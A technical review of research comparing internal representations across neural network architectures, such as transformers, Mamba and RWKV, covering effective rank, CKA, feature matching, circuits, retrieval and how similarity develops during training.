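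In experiments with small networks, recurrent models also differ from one another. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis*, trained networks to track five objects through a series of rearrangements. An LSTM was perfect at every length tested. A state-space model with Mamba's kind of gating stayed at chance, and an eight-layer transformer that had mastered simple swaps failed once sequences exceeded the training length. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) reports that Mamba succeeded where an LSTM failed on a different task, inferring which of five hidden states is generating a sequence. Mamba's final-layer vectors formed five clusters, one per hidden state, as a transformer's do. The strongest direction held only 22% of the variance, so this shared arrangement was spread over many directions.

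### One dominant direction or many

The same spread appears in full-sized language models. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026), in *Global Divergence, Local Convergence*, collected about 500,000 token vectors from educational web pages at every layer of several models. They measured the share of variance along the first principal component and the effective rank, which is roughly the number of directions in use:

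$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k\log p_k\Big), \qquad p_k=\frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j\sigma_j}$$

The singular value σ<sub>k</sub> measures how far the vectors extend along the k-th direction. Four equally strong directions give an effective rank of 4. If one of them accounts for 97% of the total and the others for 1% each, the effective rank is 1.2.

A single direction dominated the variance in the transformers Pythia-1.4B and Falcon-7B. Mamba-1.4B and FalconMamba-7B spread the variance much more evenly across directions, and each had a higher effective rank than the transformer of the same size at all but the final layers.

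Jamba2 is a hybrid that interleaves attention layers with Mamba layers, so the two types can be compared within one network. The effective rank fell and the first component's share rose after each attention layer, and the Mamba layers that followed gradually reversed both changes. All the layers share the same training data, so differences in data cannot explain this alternation, and attention is the likely cause.

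Hoang, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Representation Flow Across Depth in State-Space and Transformer Architectures*, help to separate what comes from the architecture from what training adds. They computed effective rank within passages of 2,000 tokens, as a fraction of the highest possible value, for 21 models. They then replaced many of the trained weights with random ones and measured again. Five of the models show the range:

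| Model | Highest layer, trained | Final layer, trained | Final layer, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B (transformer) | 0.470 | 0.444 | 0.213 |
| Mamba-1.4B (state-space) | 0.558 | 0.201 | 0.625 |
| RWKV-7-1.5B (recurrent) | 0.466 | 0.311 | 0.623 |
| Gated DeltaNet-1.3B (recurrent) | 0.431 | 0.407 | 0.774 |
| Mamba2Attn-2.7B (hybrid) | 0.536 | 0.160 | 0.623 |

With random weights, Pythia uses far fewer directions than Mamba, so the narrowness of transformers does not depend on what they learn. (Qwen2.5-32B, a much larger transformer, was an exception, at 0.554.) Training then broadened Pythia's final layer and narrowed Mamba's so much that their order reversed. Recurrence doesn't necessarily cause this late narrowing, since Gated DeltaNet largely avoided it, and adding attention doesn't prevent it, as Mamba2Attn shows. The contrast between one dominant direction and many therefore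 describes these networks' middle layers much better than their outputs.

### Different shapes, similar capacity

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz found little sign that Mamba holds more information than Pythia, although it spreads its variance over more directions. They trained autoencoders to compress and reconstruct a layer's vectors through a bottleneck of limited width, replaced one token's vector with its reconstruction, and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. The changes were similar in Pythia and Mamba at nearly every depth. The exception was Mamba's last layer, which was much more sensitive to the replacement.

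With that layer left out, the correlation between the two models' damage profiles was 0.86 with a 64-dimension bottleneck and 0.91 with a 512-dimension one. A stricter coefficient, which also penalises differences in the amount of damage, gave 0.64 and 0.83. The profiles thus have much the same shape, but the amount of damage matches less well at 64 dimensions.

They also trained linear classifiers to predict facts, such as a person's occupation or a country's capital, from the vectors of words in Wikipedia sentences. Limiting a classifier to a given number of dimensions reduced its accuracy by about the same amount in both architectures. Removing the strongest principal components also reduced accuracy about equally in both, so Pythia's dominant direction does not hold most of this factual information. These tests compare how much information each model holds and how compactly, but not how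 the information is arranged.

### Why whitening comes before CKA

Linear CKA compares the arrangements directly, but because a few strong directions can decide its score, a comparison between Pythia and Mamba could come down to whether Mamba happens to share Pythia's one dominant direction. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz reduce this problem by whitening each model's vectors first:

$$\tilde X = X\,\Sigma_X^{-1/2}, \qquad \tilde Y = Y\,\Sigma_Y^{-1/2}$$

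Σ<sub>X</sub> and Σ<sub>Y</sub> are the covariance matrices of the two models' vectors over 10,000 tokens of general text. Whitening gives every direction the same variance on that text. For two layers of equal width, linear CKA on those tokens then equals the average squared canonical correlation, so directions that had low variance before whitening count as much as those that had high variance.

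For the comparisons on facts, the researchers kept the whitening matrices from general text, because whitening the vectors for one relation, such as "continent", by their own covariance would have erased the structure they wanted to compare.

Whitened CKA was low on general text but much higher within a single relation. The gap also appears without whitening, where CKA averaged 0.78 within relations and 0.52 on general text. Part of it may come from sample size. These models have 2,048 units per layer, and at that width the formula for unrelated noise gives a CKA of 0.67 on 1,000 inputs and 0.17 on 10,000. The inflation should be milder in real layers, but it would still raise CKA more for a relation with about 1,000 facts than for a corpus sample ten times as large. Shuffling the facts within each relation would show how large the inflation is.

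Repeated names may also contribute to the scores. The researchers took the vector at the end of the object's name, and many facts about continents end in the same few names. Two models would score well on these facts just by grouping each name's occurrences together.

To compare representations of individual tokens, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz used mutual k-NN with 10,000 tokens and k = 10, a setting in which unrelated networks would score 0.001. Pythia and Mamba agreed closely at similar relative depths, and Pythia reached this agreement early in training. Falcon-7B and FalconMamba-7B showed the same pattern. Repeated words may raise these scores too, since the nearest neighbours of one "however" are probably other occurrences of "however". Allowing each word only once in the probe set would test how far the agreement extends to meaning. Still, Pythia and Mamba share many neighbourhoods, although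 their overall geometry is very different.

### Matching individual features

Sparse autoencoders let researchers compare the individual features of two models. In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) trained a separate autoencoder with 24,576 features on each layer of Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M. They ran both models on a million tokens of web text and, for each Pythia feature, found the Mamba feature whose activity correlated most strongly with it. For comparison, they repeated the search with a second Pythia trained from a different random seed, and with a second set of autoencoders trained on the original Pythia.

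| Pythia features compared with | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| A second set of autoencoders on the same Pythia | 0.81 |
| A Pythia with a different random seed | 0.76 |
| Mamba | 0.74 |

Changing the architecture lowered the average by only 0.02 more than changing the seed did. More than 60% of the features matched about as well in Mamba as in the second Pythia, but individual units showed almost no correspondence between the architectures. RWKV's results were similar to Mamba's, with slightly lower correlations.

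The true gap may be somewhat larger than 0.02 because Mamba has twice as many layers as Pythia. Each Pythia feature had about 590,000 candidate matches in Mamba but only 295,000 in the second Pythia, so a chance match was more likely in Mamba. The baseline uses only one alternative seed, although it includes the autoencoders' errors because it uses autoencoders on both sides.

Simple features matched best. Features with correlations near 1 typically responded to one particular token, such as a punctuation mark or a word ending, while features for broader themes usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. Matching features also tended to occur at similar relative depths, and a feature in Pythia's layer l was most likely to have its match near Mamba's layer 2l.

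Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026) report in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* that 99.98% of Mamba's features have a counterpart in Pythia. They compared the middle layers of Mamba-130M and the smaller Pythia-70M on ten million tokens of Wikipedia, treating each feature as either on or off at each token. They counted two features as counterparts if their Jaccard similarity was above 0.35, meaning that more than 35% of the tokens that activated either feature activated both.

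That threshold is lenient. If two features are active equally often, a score of 0.35 means that they coincide on 52% of their activations and miss each other on the rest. Chance can produce the same score when features are active often enough. Two unrelated features, each active on a share q of the tokens, have an expected score of about

$$J = \frac{q}{2-q}$$

The score expected by chance is 0.005 for two features that are each active on 1% of tokens, but 0.33 if each is active on half of them. A Pythia feature that is active on almost every token would score 0.40 with any Mamba feature active on 40% of tokens, whatever the two represent. Without the features' activity rates or a shuffled baseline, readers can't tell whether a score of 0.35 is far above chance or close to it.

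The distribution of scores gives more reason for doubt. Nagaraj and colleagues chose the threshold after seeing the scores, and every best match lay between 0.234 and 0.412. Wang and colleagues found that over 30% of Pythia's features had a near-perfect match in Mamba. If the autoencoders had recovered similar features here, at least the detectors for single tokens should have scored close to 1, but no pair did. Features that activate too often could produce such a narrow band. The Pythia dictionary was also more than twice as large as Mamba's (32,768 features against 12,288), which gave every Mamba feature more possible matches. Nagaraj and colleagues describe the cut-offs as descriptive rather than absolute standards, and the 99.98% figure adds very little to the earlier study.

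### The same circuit, one position later

Matching features could still take part in different computations. The best-studied computation in small language models is induction, which continues a repeated pattern. If a text contains "Harry Potter" and later "Harry", an induction circuit predicts "Potter". In a transformer, one attention head copies information about "Harry" to the position of "Potter". When "Harry" appears again, a head in a later layer attends to the position that carries this information and raises the probability of "Potter" as the next word.

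Wang and colleagues looked for the equivalent in Mamba by path patching. They replaced one internal signal at a time with the signal from an altered text and measured the effect on the correct next token. Replacing the state of layer 17 just before the second "Harry" lowered the logit of "Potter" by 8 to 10. The effect was smaller for layer 20 (0.7 to 2) and negligible for most other layers.

They then traced how the information entered layer 17. Altering the input to the state at "Potter" made no difference, but altering it one position later, at "said", lowered the logit by 9 to 17. Mamba's short convolution had combined "Harry" and "Potter" at "said" and written them into the state together. The researchers saw the same delay in a task about who receives an object and could not explain it. The architecture does not seem to require the delay, since the convolution already has both words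 available at "Potter".

Wang and colleagues conclude that the two architectures implement the same algorithm. Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) make that claim more precise in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*. They trained small networks on lists of pairs followed by a query, such as "A 2 C 3 F 9 C", where the answer is 3. They corrupted the relevant key, then restored the original signal at different points to see where this recovered the answer. In transformers, restoring the signal at the value, "3", recovered the answer, which shows that the network had stored the pair there for a later layer to find. In nearly all the Mamba networks, restoring the signal there did not recover the answer, because a single layer both formed the association and retrieved it.

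Mamba failed on this task without the convolution, and also when the convolution covered only the current token. It could learn the task once the convolution also covered one earlier token. Arora and colleagues also built a harder version in which a key and its value need not be adjacent. Mamba could learn this version without the convolution, using a two-layer mechanism like the transformer's. So both architectures store key-value pairs and look them up, but where they store them and how many layers they need depend on the components available.

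### Retrieval from a long text

A circuit that works on short patterns may still fail when the state must hold many facts. Chen and colleagues tested Pythia, Mamba and RWKV-4 at sizes from 70 million to 3 billion parameters by planting simple facts in text from the Pile and asking for one of them. When the text contained 16 facts in 1,900 tokens and the target fact came early, accuracy for models of about 2.8 billion parameters was 0.345 for Pythia, 0.05 for Mamba and 0.00 for RWKV.

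The threshold set in advance was a lead of at least 30 percentage points. Pythia led Mamba by 29.5 points with 200 questions and 32.0 with 1,000, so it narrowly met the threshold on the larger set. The lead was smaller in the other conditions, falling to 18.7 points with 64 facts, but Pythia came first and RWKV last in all ten comparisons at matched size. Mamba-1.4B's accuracy rose from 0.065 for facts early in the text to 0.326 for late ones, as expected if its state decays, while Pythia-2.8B's was almost the same at both ends.

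The models' representations nevertheless became more alike with size. Chen and colleagues computed mutual k-NN on 1,024 short passages, using the highest-scoring pair of layers for each pair of models. Agreement between families rose with scale in all three pairings and passed 0.7, compared with 0.01 by chance. This method favours deeper models because they have more pairs of layers to choose from, though the effect of chance should be small with mutual k-NN.

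Pairs of models with more similar representations tended to have larger gaps in retrieval accuracy (rank correlation +0.48, or +0.30 after adjusting for size). If similar representations brought similar abilities, one would expect smaller gaps. Chen and colleagues hypothesized that representations can converge without abilities converging, and had specified that a significantly negative correlation would count against this.

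The positive sign may not hold in general. The smallest models probably have the lowest neighbourhood agreement, and they all retrieve badly, so the retrieval gaps between them are small. Larger Pythia models can retrieve, and the gaps widen. Adjusting for the average model size in each pair removes only part of this pattern. The 74 pairs also come from just 15 models, so they are far from independent. The result does show that models can have similar neighbourhoods on short passages and still differ greatly in retrieval, which those passages hardly test.

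### Why Mamba retrieves badly

State-space models are worse than transformers at copying and recall partly because a fixed-size state cannot store an unlimited number of unrelated facts, but the size of the state is not the only cause. *Transformers are SSMs* (2024), which introduced Mamba-2, found it much better at recall than the original Mamba even with states of the same size. In *Mimetic Initialization Helps State Space Models Learn to Recall* (2024), Trockman, Harutyunyan and colleagues made copying and recall substantially easier for Mamba to learn by changing only its initial weights, so part of the weakness lies in training.

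Yarden and colleagues greatly reduced how much the state had to store by giving the question first. They gave two Mamba-2 models of 7 to 8 billion parameters a name, then a long phone book, and asked for that person's number. The models needed to keep only one entry, but accuracy still fell as the phone book grew. Putting the word "target" in front of the right entry more than doubled one model's accuracy on long phone books.

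The gate Δ<sub>t</sub> caused the failure. When the researchers copied the gate values for the number's ten digits from a run with the word "target" into a run without it, accuracy rose almost to that of the marked run. Simply enlarging those gates made retrieval nearly perfect. Linear classifiers showed why the gates are usually too small. Without the marker, a digit's vector took nearly ten layers to fully reflect that the digit belonged to the requested entry, and the gates took several more. Some of the layers that had to write the number into the state came before that point. The vectors in those layers can contain the right information about relevance while the state still lacks the number, so comparing residual streams alone could miss the failure.

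Hybrid models add attention to give a recurrent network direct access to earlier text. Chen and colleagues trained a small recurrent network with a state of 64 numbers to recall 128 pairs, and its error rate was 99.4%. Adding one attention layer that covered the whole text cut the error rate to 6%, and doubling the training nearly eliminated errors. An attention layer limited to recent tokens did not help. A two-layer network with only attention had a 91% error rate, which Chen and colleagues attribute to a training failure at this small scale.

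They had also predicted that the recurrent and attention layers of a successful hybrid would represent inputs similarly, but this was wrong. The mutual k-NN score between the two kinds of layer was 0.576 before training, 0.376 in trained hybrids that failed the task and 0.284 in those that solved it. Untrained layers have similar representations because both still largely reflect the arrangement of their shared input. As the hybrids learned the task, the two kinds of layer came to perform different functions.

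## When in training and at which layers similarity appears

Comparing networks only after training cannot show when their similarity arose. Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025), in *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, count this practice among the main gaps in the literature. To track similarity during training, researchers save checkpoints at intervals. They then compare each layer either with its own final state (within-run convergence) or with a layer of another network, ideally one saved at the same step (cross-model convergence).

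A layer's similarity to its own final state always ends at 1, because the last comparison is between the final checkpoint and itself. The useful information is how quickly each layer approaches 1 and the order in which the layers do so.

### Lower layers settle first

Raghu and colleagues, who introduced SVCCA in 2017, trained a convolutional network and a residual network on CIFAR-10. They compared every layer at many points in training with every layer of the finished network. Layers near the input reached their final form first and higher layers followed, although the very top layers were an exception. In a stacked LSTM trained to predict words in the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, the lower layers also settled before the higher ones.

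Morcos and colleagues confirmed this order in LSTM language models trained on the Penn Treebank and on the larger WikiText-2. It was clear with projection-weighted CCA, but in a deeper LSTM the result changed noticeably when they used the plain mean, which gives full weight to directions that never settle. To show this, they compared the 100 directions in a layer that had changed least between an early checkpoint and the midpoint of training with the 100 that had changed most. The stable directions stayed stable throughout training, while the others soon lost their correlation with the layer. Whether a layer counts as settled therefore depends on how much weight the measure gives to directions that may be mostly noise.

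The training schedule also affects when layers settle. Saini, Devineni and Papalexakis (2021), in *Subspace Clustering Based Analysis of Neural Networks*, trained three kinds of convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They described each layer by a graph that links each image to the few others whose representations best reconstruct its own, and used CKA to compare the graph at each epoch (one pass through the data) with the final graph. They started with a learning rate of 0.1 and multiplied it by 0.2 every 30 epochs. At each drop, the layers jumped towards their final state. The deeper layers jumped most, since the shallow ones were already close to theirs. Linear CKA on the same networks showed layers settling much earlier and in a clearer order from shallow to deep, so when a layer appears to settle depends on the measure.

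In transformers, earlier layers settle before later ones. *Tending Towards Stability* (Diehl Martinez, Lesci and Buttery, 2024) found this order in all five Pythia models it studied, which had 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters and were trained for 143,000 steps on the same text. It compared what each attention or feed-forward sublayer adds to the residual stream during training with what it adds at the end. The larger models settled faster overall. After 20% of training, the average CKA with the final state was 0.8 for feed-forward sublayers and 0.7 for attention sublayers in the largest model, and about 0.5 in the two smallest. Most of the difference came from the later layers, which in small models reached their final state only towards the end of training.

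Layer width cannot explain the bottom-up order within a model, because these additions have the same width at every layer. It could affect the comparison between model sizes, because the larger models have wider layers. The larger Pythia models also trained with lower learning rates, which could slow late changes. *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025) studied models of up to 410 million parameters with a different measure, based on dictionaries built from each checkpoint's activations. It also found that early layers settle first, but even the first two layers stopped changing only in the last third of training.

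Part of the order may follow from how networks are built. A layer's representation depends on all the weights below it but not on those above, so a change in layer 1 can alter the representation at every later layer. Upper layers could therefore look less settled even if the weights at every depth stopped changing at the same time.

### Freeze training

Raghu and colleagues based a training method, freeze training, on this observation. In the convolutional network, they stopped updating each layer at a point in training proportional to its depth. For example, in a ten-layer network trained for 100 epochs, layer 1 would stop after 10 epochs, layer 2 after 20 and so on. In the residual network, they froze whole blocks on a similar schedule.

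With ten layers, this schedule skips 45% of the layer updates. The frozen layers still process every image, so total computation falls by less than 45%. Averaged over ten runs, accuracy on new CIFAR-10 images improved in both networks. Late changes to the lower layers were therefore unnecessary for this task and may have encouraged overfitting.

A layer can settle early in training without resembling the same layer in another network. Raghu and colleagues compared two copies of a convolutional network trained from different random starts. After training, the copies were similar in their first and last layers but differed in the middle.

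They also compared the convolutional network with the residual network. The lower layers were noticeably similar, and similarity fell steadily towards the top. In these small image networks, the layers that settle first are therefore also among the most similar across models, but layers that settle later can be similar too, as the last layers of the two random starts were.

### Pythia and Mamba during training

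Ben-Artzy and Schwartz measured convergence during training by comparing checkpoints of the transformer Pythia with Mamba. By step 5,000, about 4% of the way through training, Pythia's similarity to Mamba had roughly reached its final level on both mutual k-NN and whitened CKA. At that step, Pythia was about as similar to Mamba as to its own final state.

The overall shape of Pythia's representations took much longer to stabilise. The share of variance along the first principal component and a score for how evenly the vectors fill the available directions settled only after about 25% of training, or roughly 36,000 steps. The effective rank rose and then fell.

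These dates come from different kinds of measurement. Mutual k-NN and CKA compare two models, while effective rank and the share of the first component describe Pythia alone. Whitening also means that CKA can level off while Pythia's dominant direction is still growing or shrinking. Whitened CKA also levelled off early on general text, but at a low value, so levelling off early does not always mean high similarity.

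Mamba has no public intermediate checkpoints, so Pythia is always compared with the finished Mamba. The comparison shows that Pythia's neighbourhoods soon resemble those of a fully trained Mamba, but not how similar the two models were at the same training step. Some of the early agreement on neighbours could also come from repeated words, because even an untrained network gives every occurrence of a word the same input vector. Similarity can even be higher before training than after it. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), CKA was 0.864 between untrained language models and 0.612 between trained ones.

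### Four phases in the outputs of different seeds

Fehlauer and colleagues compared models at the same step. They used five training runs at each of five Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with runs of one size differing only in their random seed. At each checkpoint, they computed the average KL divergence between the runs' next-token probabilities on 4,662 tokens of held-out text. A lower divergence means closer agreement. Agreement went through four phases:

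| Phase | Training steps | Agreement between seeds | Predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | up to 16 | hardly changes | all tokens about equally likely |
| Sharp convergence | 16 to 256 | rises quickly | follow the overall frequency of each token |
| Sharp divergence | 256 to 2,000 | falls quickly | begin to use the context |
| Slow reconvergence | from 2,000 | rises slowly in larger models | make better use of distant context |

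The third phase is surprising because the models diverge from each other even as their predictions improve. Suppose there are four possible next tokens, and the true probabilities are 50% for A, 50% for B and zero for the other two. Two models that give each token 25% agree perfectly, and each has a KL divergence of 0.69 from the truth. Later, one model gives A 70% and B 20%, the other gives A 20% and B 70%, and both give the remaining tokens 5% each. Each model is now only 0.29 from the truth, but because they err in opposite directions, the divergence between them has risen from 0 to 0.63.

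The fourth phase begins at about the time the models get better at using earlier text to predict later tokens, an ability that researchers associate with induction circuits. Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that these circuits may help stabilise training, though the only evidence is that the two changes coincide. Only the larger models clearly reconverged, and the smallest ended training with about the same agreement as at the start.

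Averages over all tokens obscure large differences between types of token. During the third phase, agreement on frequent tokens levelled off at a fairly high value, while agreement on rare tokens fell sharply and finished lower than before training. Agreement also ended higher on function words, which tend to be frequent, than on content words. A regression that included both frequency and part of speech supported the same conclusions. These differences were almost absent in the first two phases, when predictions barely depended on context.

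A test in which models choose between a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence showed broadly the same phases. MultiBERT, a set of models that fill in missing words, has no checkpoints between the start and step 20,000, but its later checkpoints also showed divergence followed by slow reconvergence. The exact boundaries between phases in Pythia are less certain because the learning rate was still rising from a very low value early in training. This probably explains the lack of change in the first phase and may have shaped the next ones.

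All of these results describe outputs, which can reveal little about hidden layers. In the second phase, a model that predicts "the" with the same probability after every context could represent those contexts in almost any way, so two models could agree closely at step 256 and have unrelated representations. The match between Pythia and Mamba at step 5,000 came soon after the low point in output agreement between seeds. This hints, but only weakly, that neighbourhoods and outputs follow different courses, because the Pythia model in that comparison was larger than any that Fehlauer and colleagues studied and its partner was a finished model. A layer-by-layer comparison of the seeds, using checkpoints from the runs they studied, could settle this.

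### Structure that appears and then fades

Representations can also lose structure that they acquired earlier. *Structure Before Collapse* (Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis, 2026) starts from the observation that language models group related contexts together, which is puzzling given the theory of neural collapse. The theory applies when every training input has one correct label, the labels are equally common, and training continues long enough. In the last layer, inputs with the same label should then merge into one point, and the points for different labels should end up equally far apart. "Red circle" would be no closer to "red square" than to "blue star". Language models come close to the one-label condition because most long contexts occur only once in the training text, each with a single next token.

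Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers on three artificial languages with known categories. In the simplest, an input consists of an arbitrary number, a shade and a kind of shape, such as "768, dark red, small circle", and the label is "red circle". There are two colours and four shapes, which makes eight labels. The researchers took the inner products between all pairs of last-layer vectors and correlated this table with two ideal ones, a form of RSA:

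- The semantic table gives a pair of inputs 2, 1 or 0, depending on how many of the two attributes (colour and shape) they share.
- The label-only table gives a pair 1 if they have the same label and 0 otherwise.

Around epoch 30, the networks' tables resembled the semantic table, with a correlation close to 1 in some networks. By epoch 10,000, they had moved towards the label-only table. The largest networks matched the semantic table most closely early on and the label-only table most closely later, so limited capacity does not explain the early grouping.

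The two ideal tables have a correlation of 0.71 because same-label pairs have the highest value in both. A fully collapsed network would therefore still score 0.71 against the semantic table. Zhao and colleagues repeated the test without same-label pairs and again found the early semantic structure.

The other two languages are closer to real ones. In one, the classes of the subject and the verb jointly determine which objects can end the sentence. In the other, the position of the deciding word depends on a tree of nested phrases. The early semantic structure faded in both, but less completely, and in the tree language the narrowest networks kept more of it than the wide ones. The effect does not require attention or depth, since it also appeared in a model that only adds up word vectors and scales the sum to length one. For that model, the researchers proved that under certain starting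 conditions the first training step moves the representation towards the semantic table, and that the best solution has the label-only form.

The stage of training can therefore matter as much as network design when comparing models. Two copies of a network at the same stage could have a score of 1, while a copy with the ideal semantic table and one with the ideal label-only table would score 0.71, even with the same architecture, data and objective.

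It is unclear how far this applies to large language models. The toy networks saw the same examples up to 10,000 times, whereas language models usually see most of their text once or a few times and might never reach the collapsed stage. Zhao and colleagues also compared each network with ideal tables, not with another network. *Alignment between Brains and AI* (2025) reports a similar rise and fall, but in similarity to brain data rather than to another model. The middle layers' similarity increased over the first 10% of training tokens and then declined moderately.

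### Matching depths in finished language models

The largest layer-by-layer comparison of fully trained language models is Wolfram and Schein (2025), *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*. They gave 2,048 web texts to 24 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and took the vector of each text's last token at the end of every layer. They computed mutual k-NN with k = 10 for every pair of layers in every pair of models.

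A text's nearest neighbours changed with depth inside each model, and they changed in much the same order in different models. For a text about ice climbing, layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B shared seven of their ten nearest neighbours, many of which ended, as web articles often do, by inviting readers to follow someone on Twitter. Layer 30 of Llama and layer 40 of Gemma shared six, but none of Llama's ten neighbours at layer 30 had been among its ten at layer 10. The models seem to group texts by the same properties at corresponding stages, even when those properties are superficial.

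Matching layers lie at only roughly the same relative depth. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and Gemma-2-9B has 42, so the layers that shared seven neighbours are 31% of the way up Llama and 48% of the way up Gemma. When Wolfram and Schein compared the 80-layer Llama-3.1-70B with the 32-layer Mistral-7B, the early layers matched almost one to one, and the larger model's extra layers corresponded to a compressed middle section in the smaller one. They suggest that all models need about the same number of layers to parse their input, but can use fewer or more for the more abstract work in the middle.

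They tested the pattern by comparing the average similarity inside a diagonal band of layer pairs with the average outside it. If the models have n and m layers, with n the larger, layer i of the deeper model and layer j of the other fall inside the band when

$$j \le i \le j+n-m$$

Nearby layers resemble each other, so an ordinary significance test would produce too many false positives. Wolfram and Schein therefore built their null distribution by cutting each table of similarity scores into 5 × 5 blocks and reassembling random blocks, which keeps the local resemblance but removes the diagonal pattern. Similarity was significantly higher inside the diagonal band than outside it for all 276 pairs of models, with a largest p-value of 0.00484.

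This result is less informative about matching depth when the two models differ more in depth, because the band is wider. The band covers 26% of the layer pairs for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, but 61% for Llama-3.1-70B and Mistral-7B. For the second pair, a significant result mainly rules out a match between the early layers of one model and the late layers of the other.

Other checks show what the pattern depends on:

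- With 2,048 texts, unrelated neighbour lists would score about 0.005, and a score above 0.02 would be extremely unlikely. The real scores were far higher.
- The pattern held for other values of k, even k = 1, and for film reviews in place of general web text.
- With random strings of characters, models still agreed on many neighbours but no longer by depth. Early and late layers all grouped strings by their last few characters, while the middle layers of different models disagreed.
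- When one model received English texts and the other received German translations, similarity was lower and the diagonal weaker, with the middle layers agreeing best.

The results on random strings show that two layers can have a high similarity score without doing corresponding work. They also make the result on web text more convincing, because a single obvious feature of the inputs would have produced agreement at all depths.

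On web text, similarity was about as high in the middle layers as at either end, unlike in Raghu and colleagues' two convolutional networks, whose middle layers differed. The use of different measures may explain some of this contrast, because layers can share many neighbours without having a high SVCCA score. The matching order does not depend on mutual k-NN, since the linear maps in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* also fit best between layers at the same relative depth, and Mahaut and Baroni found a similar rule in most of their vision models.

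The 24 models provide fewer than 24 independent cases because they come from five developers, nine are versions of Llama 3, and several were instruction-tuned from the weights of others in the set. Only one, Falcon Mamba, is a state-space model. The developers' training texts probably overlap too, so the shared progression could just as easily come from shared data as from a general tendency of language models.

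Later training can also change part of the progression across layers. Wolfram and Schein compared Gemma-2-9B with its instruction-tuned version. The two models agreed strongly at every depth on web text, but their later layers agreed much less on prompts designed to test instruction-following.

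## Surveys of many released models

A survey of released models measures the similarity of every pair and tests which attributes predict it. With 64 models, there are 64 × 63 / 2 = 2,016 pairs. That number overstates the evidence, because each model appears in 63 pairs and one unusual model can shift all of their scores.

The effects of correlated attributes are also hard to separate. Bangachev and colleagues related the similarity of 435 pairs of models to the models' attributes. Because attributes such as depth and size were clearly correlated, they used ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients. This makes the coefficients stable, but they don't show which attribute affects similarity. If two attributes always rise together and only one affects similarity, ridge regression gives each of them half of the effect.

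### How alike 64 vision models are

*Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* surveys 30 supervised, 20 self-supervised and 14 image-text models. Of these, 40 are transformers and 24 are convolutional networks, and all have between 12 million and 1.4 billion parameters. Ciernik and colleagues compared the models on 23 image datasets, including general photographs, single-subject collections (such as flowers or cars), satellite images, medical images and textures. Their main measure was linear CKA on up to 10,000 images per dataset.

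The image-text models were the most alike, whatever their architecture or training data. This was clearest on natural photographs. On satellite images and microscope images of tissue, some self-supervised models were the most alike. The similarity of supervised models depended most on the dataset. It was high on photographs of pets but low on ImageNet.

Ciernik and colleagues also asked whether the pairs of models most similar on one dataset are also the most similar on another. Suppose three pairs score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 on photographs, and 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 on satellite images. The models are less alike on average on satellite images, but the correlation between the two lists is 1 because the scores have the same order and relative spacing.

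This correlation averaged 0.756 across all 253 pairs of datasets, with a standard deviation of 0.124. On average, the scores on one dataset account for just under 60% of the variance in the scores on another. Model pairs rank in a fairly similar order from one dataset to the next, although their individual similarity scores do not carry over.

The self-supervised models had the most consistent rankings, even when paired with models trained on other objectives. Rankings were least consistent for pairs of one image-text model and one supervised model. Architecture mattered little, although pairing a convolutional network with a transformer gave slightly less consistent rankings than pairing two convolutional networks or two transformers. Models of similar size also gave more consistent rankings than models of very different sizes, but size had a smaller effect than the objective.

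### Why self-supervised models have stable rankings

Ciernik and colleagues suggest that supervised and image-text models learn features tied to the categories named in their labels or captions, and that these features transfer poorly to images without those categories. They also point out that the self-supervised models learned very different tasks, such as solving jigsaw puzzles and reconstructing hidden patches.

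That variety could raise the correlation by itself. Suppose each pair of models has a true similarity, and each dataset adds random variation with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the true similarities have a standard deviation of 0.2, the correlation between two datasets is 0.94. If they have a standard deviation of 0.05, the correlation is 0.5. A group whose pairs are all about equally similar, such as the image-text group, can therefore have a less consistent ranking even if its scores are just as stable.

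Wide layers have higher CKA scores by chance, and this would recur on every dataset, so layer width could also add to the consistency unless the scores were debiased. Width is unlikely to explain the effect of the objective, since Ciernik and colleagues found the same pattern with RSA.

They also checked how consistently the similarities of six "anchor" models to other models carried over between datasets. The anchors were a ResNet-50 and a large vision transformer for each of the three objectives. For all six, the similarities to self-supervised models were the most consistent, so the result does not depend on the anchor's architecture or size.

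The anchors still differed in their training data. The image-text anchors learned from at least 400 million captioned pictures, the self-supervised transformer, DINOv2, from 142 million images, and the supervised ResNet-50 from about 1.3 million. The anchor test therefore does not separate the effect of the objective from the effect of the training data. Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by training CLIP and DINO on the same images.

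Wu and colleagues compared 35 models trained on ImageNet-1k. Similarity measures based on distances or on matching units reliably separated the supervised convolutional networks from the self-supervised ones. The objective therefore affects similarity even when the data are the same. Wu and colleagues could not test the effect of captions with this set because it contains no image-text models.

### Less diverse training images

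The 64-model survey left out models trained on specialised or synthetic images, so it provides little evidence about the effect of narrow training data. In an appendix, Ciernik and colleagues compared four supervised convolutional networks trained on ImageNet-1k with supervised networks of the same four designs trained on Places365, a collection of scene images.

The networks trained on scenes had more consistent rankings. The researchers suggest that a narrow domain leaves fewer good solutions, while the variety in ImageNet lets networks find different ones. That would count against the multitask argument, in which more varied demands leave fewer adequate representations. But the test measures how stable the rankings are, not how similar the networks are. Each correlation is also computed from only six points, one for each pair of the four networks.

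### Similarity and gaps in accuracy

For each dataset, Ciernik and colleagues also trained linear classifiers on the models' representations and compared each pair of models' difference in accuracy with the pair's CKA. On most single-subject datasets, such as flowers and pets, models with similar representations also had similar accuracy. This relationship was weaker on ImageNet than on any of the other 22 datasets, and many pairs of accurate models had quite different representations there.

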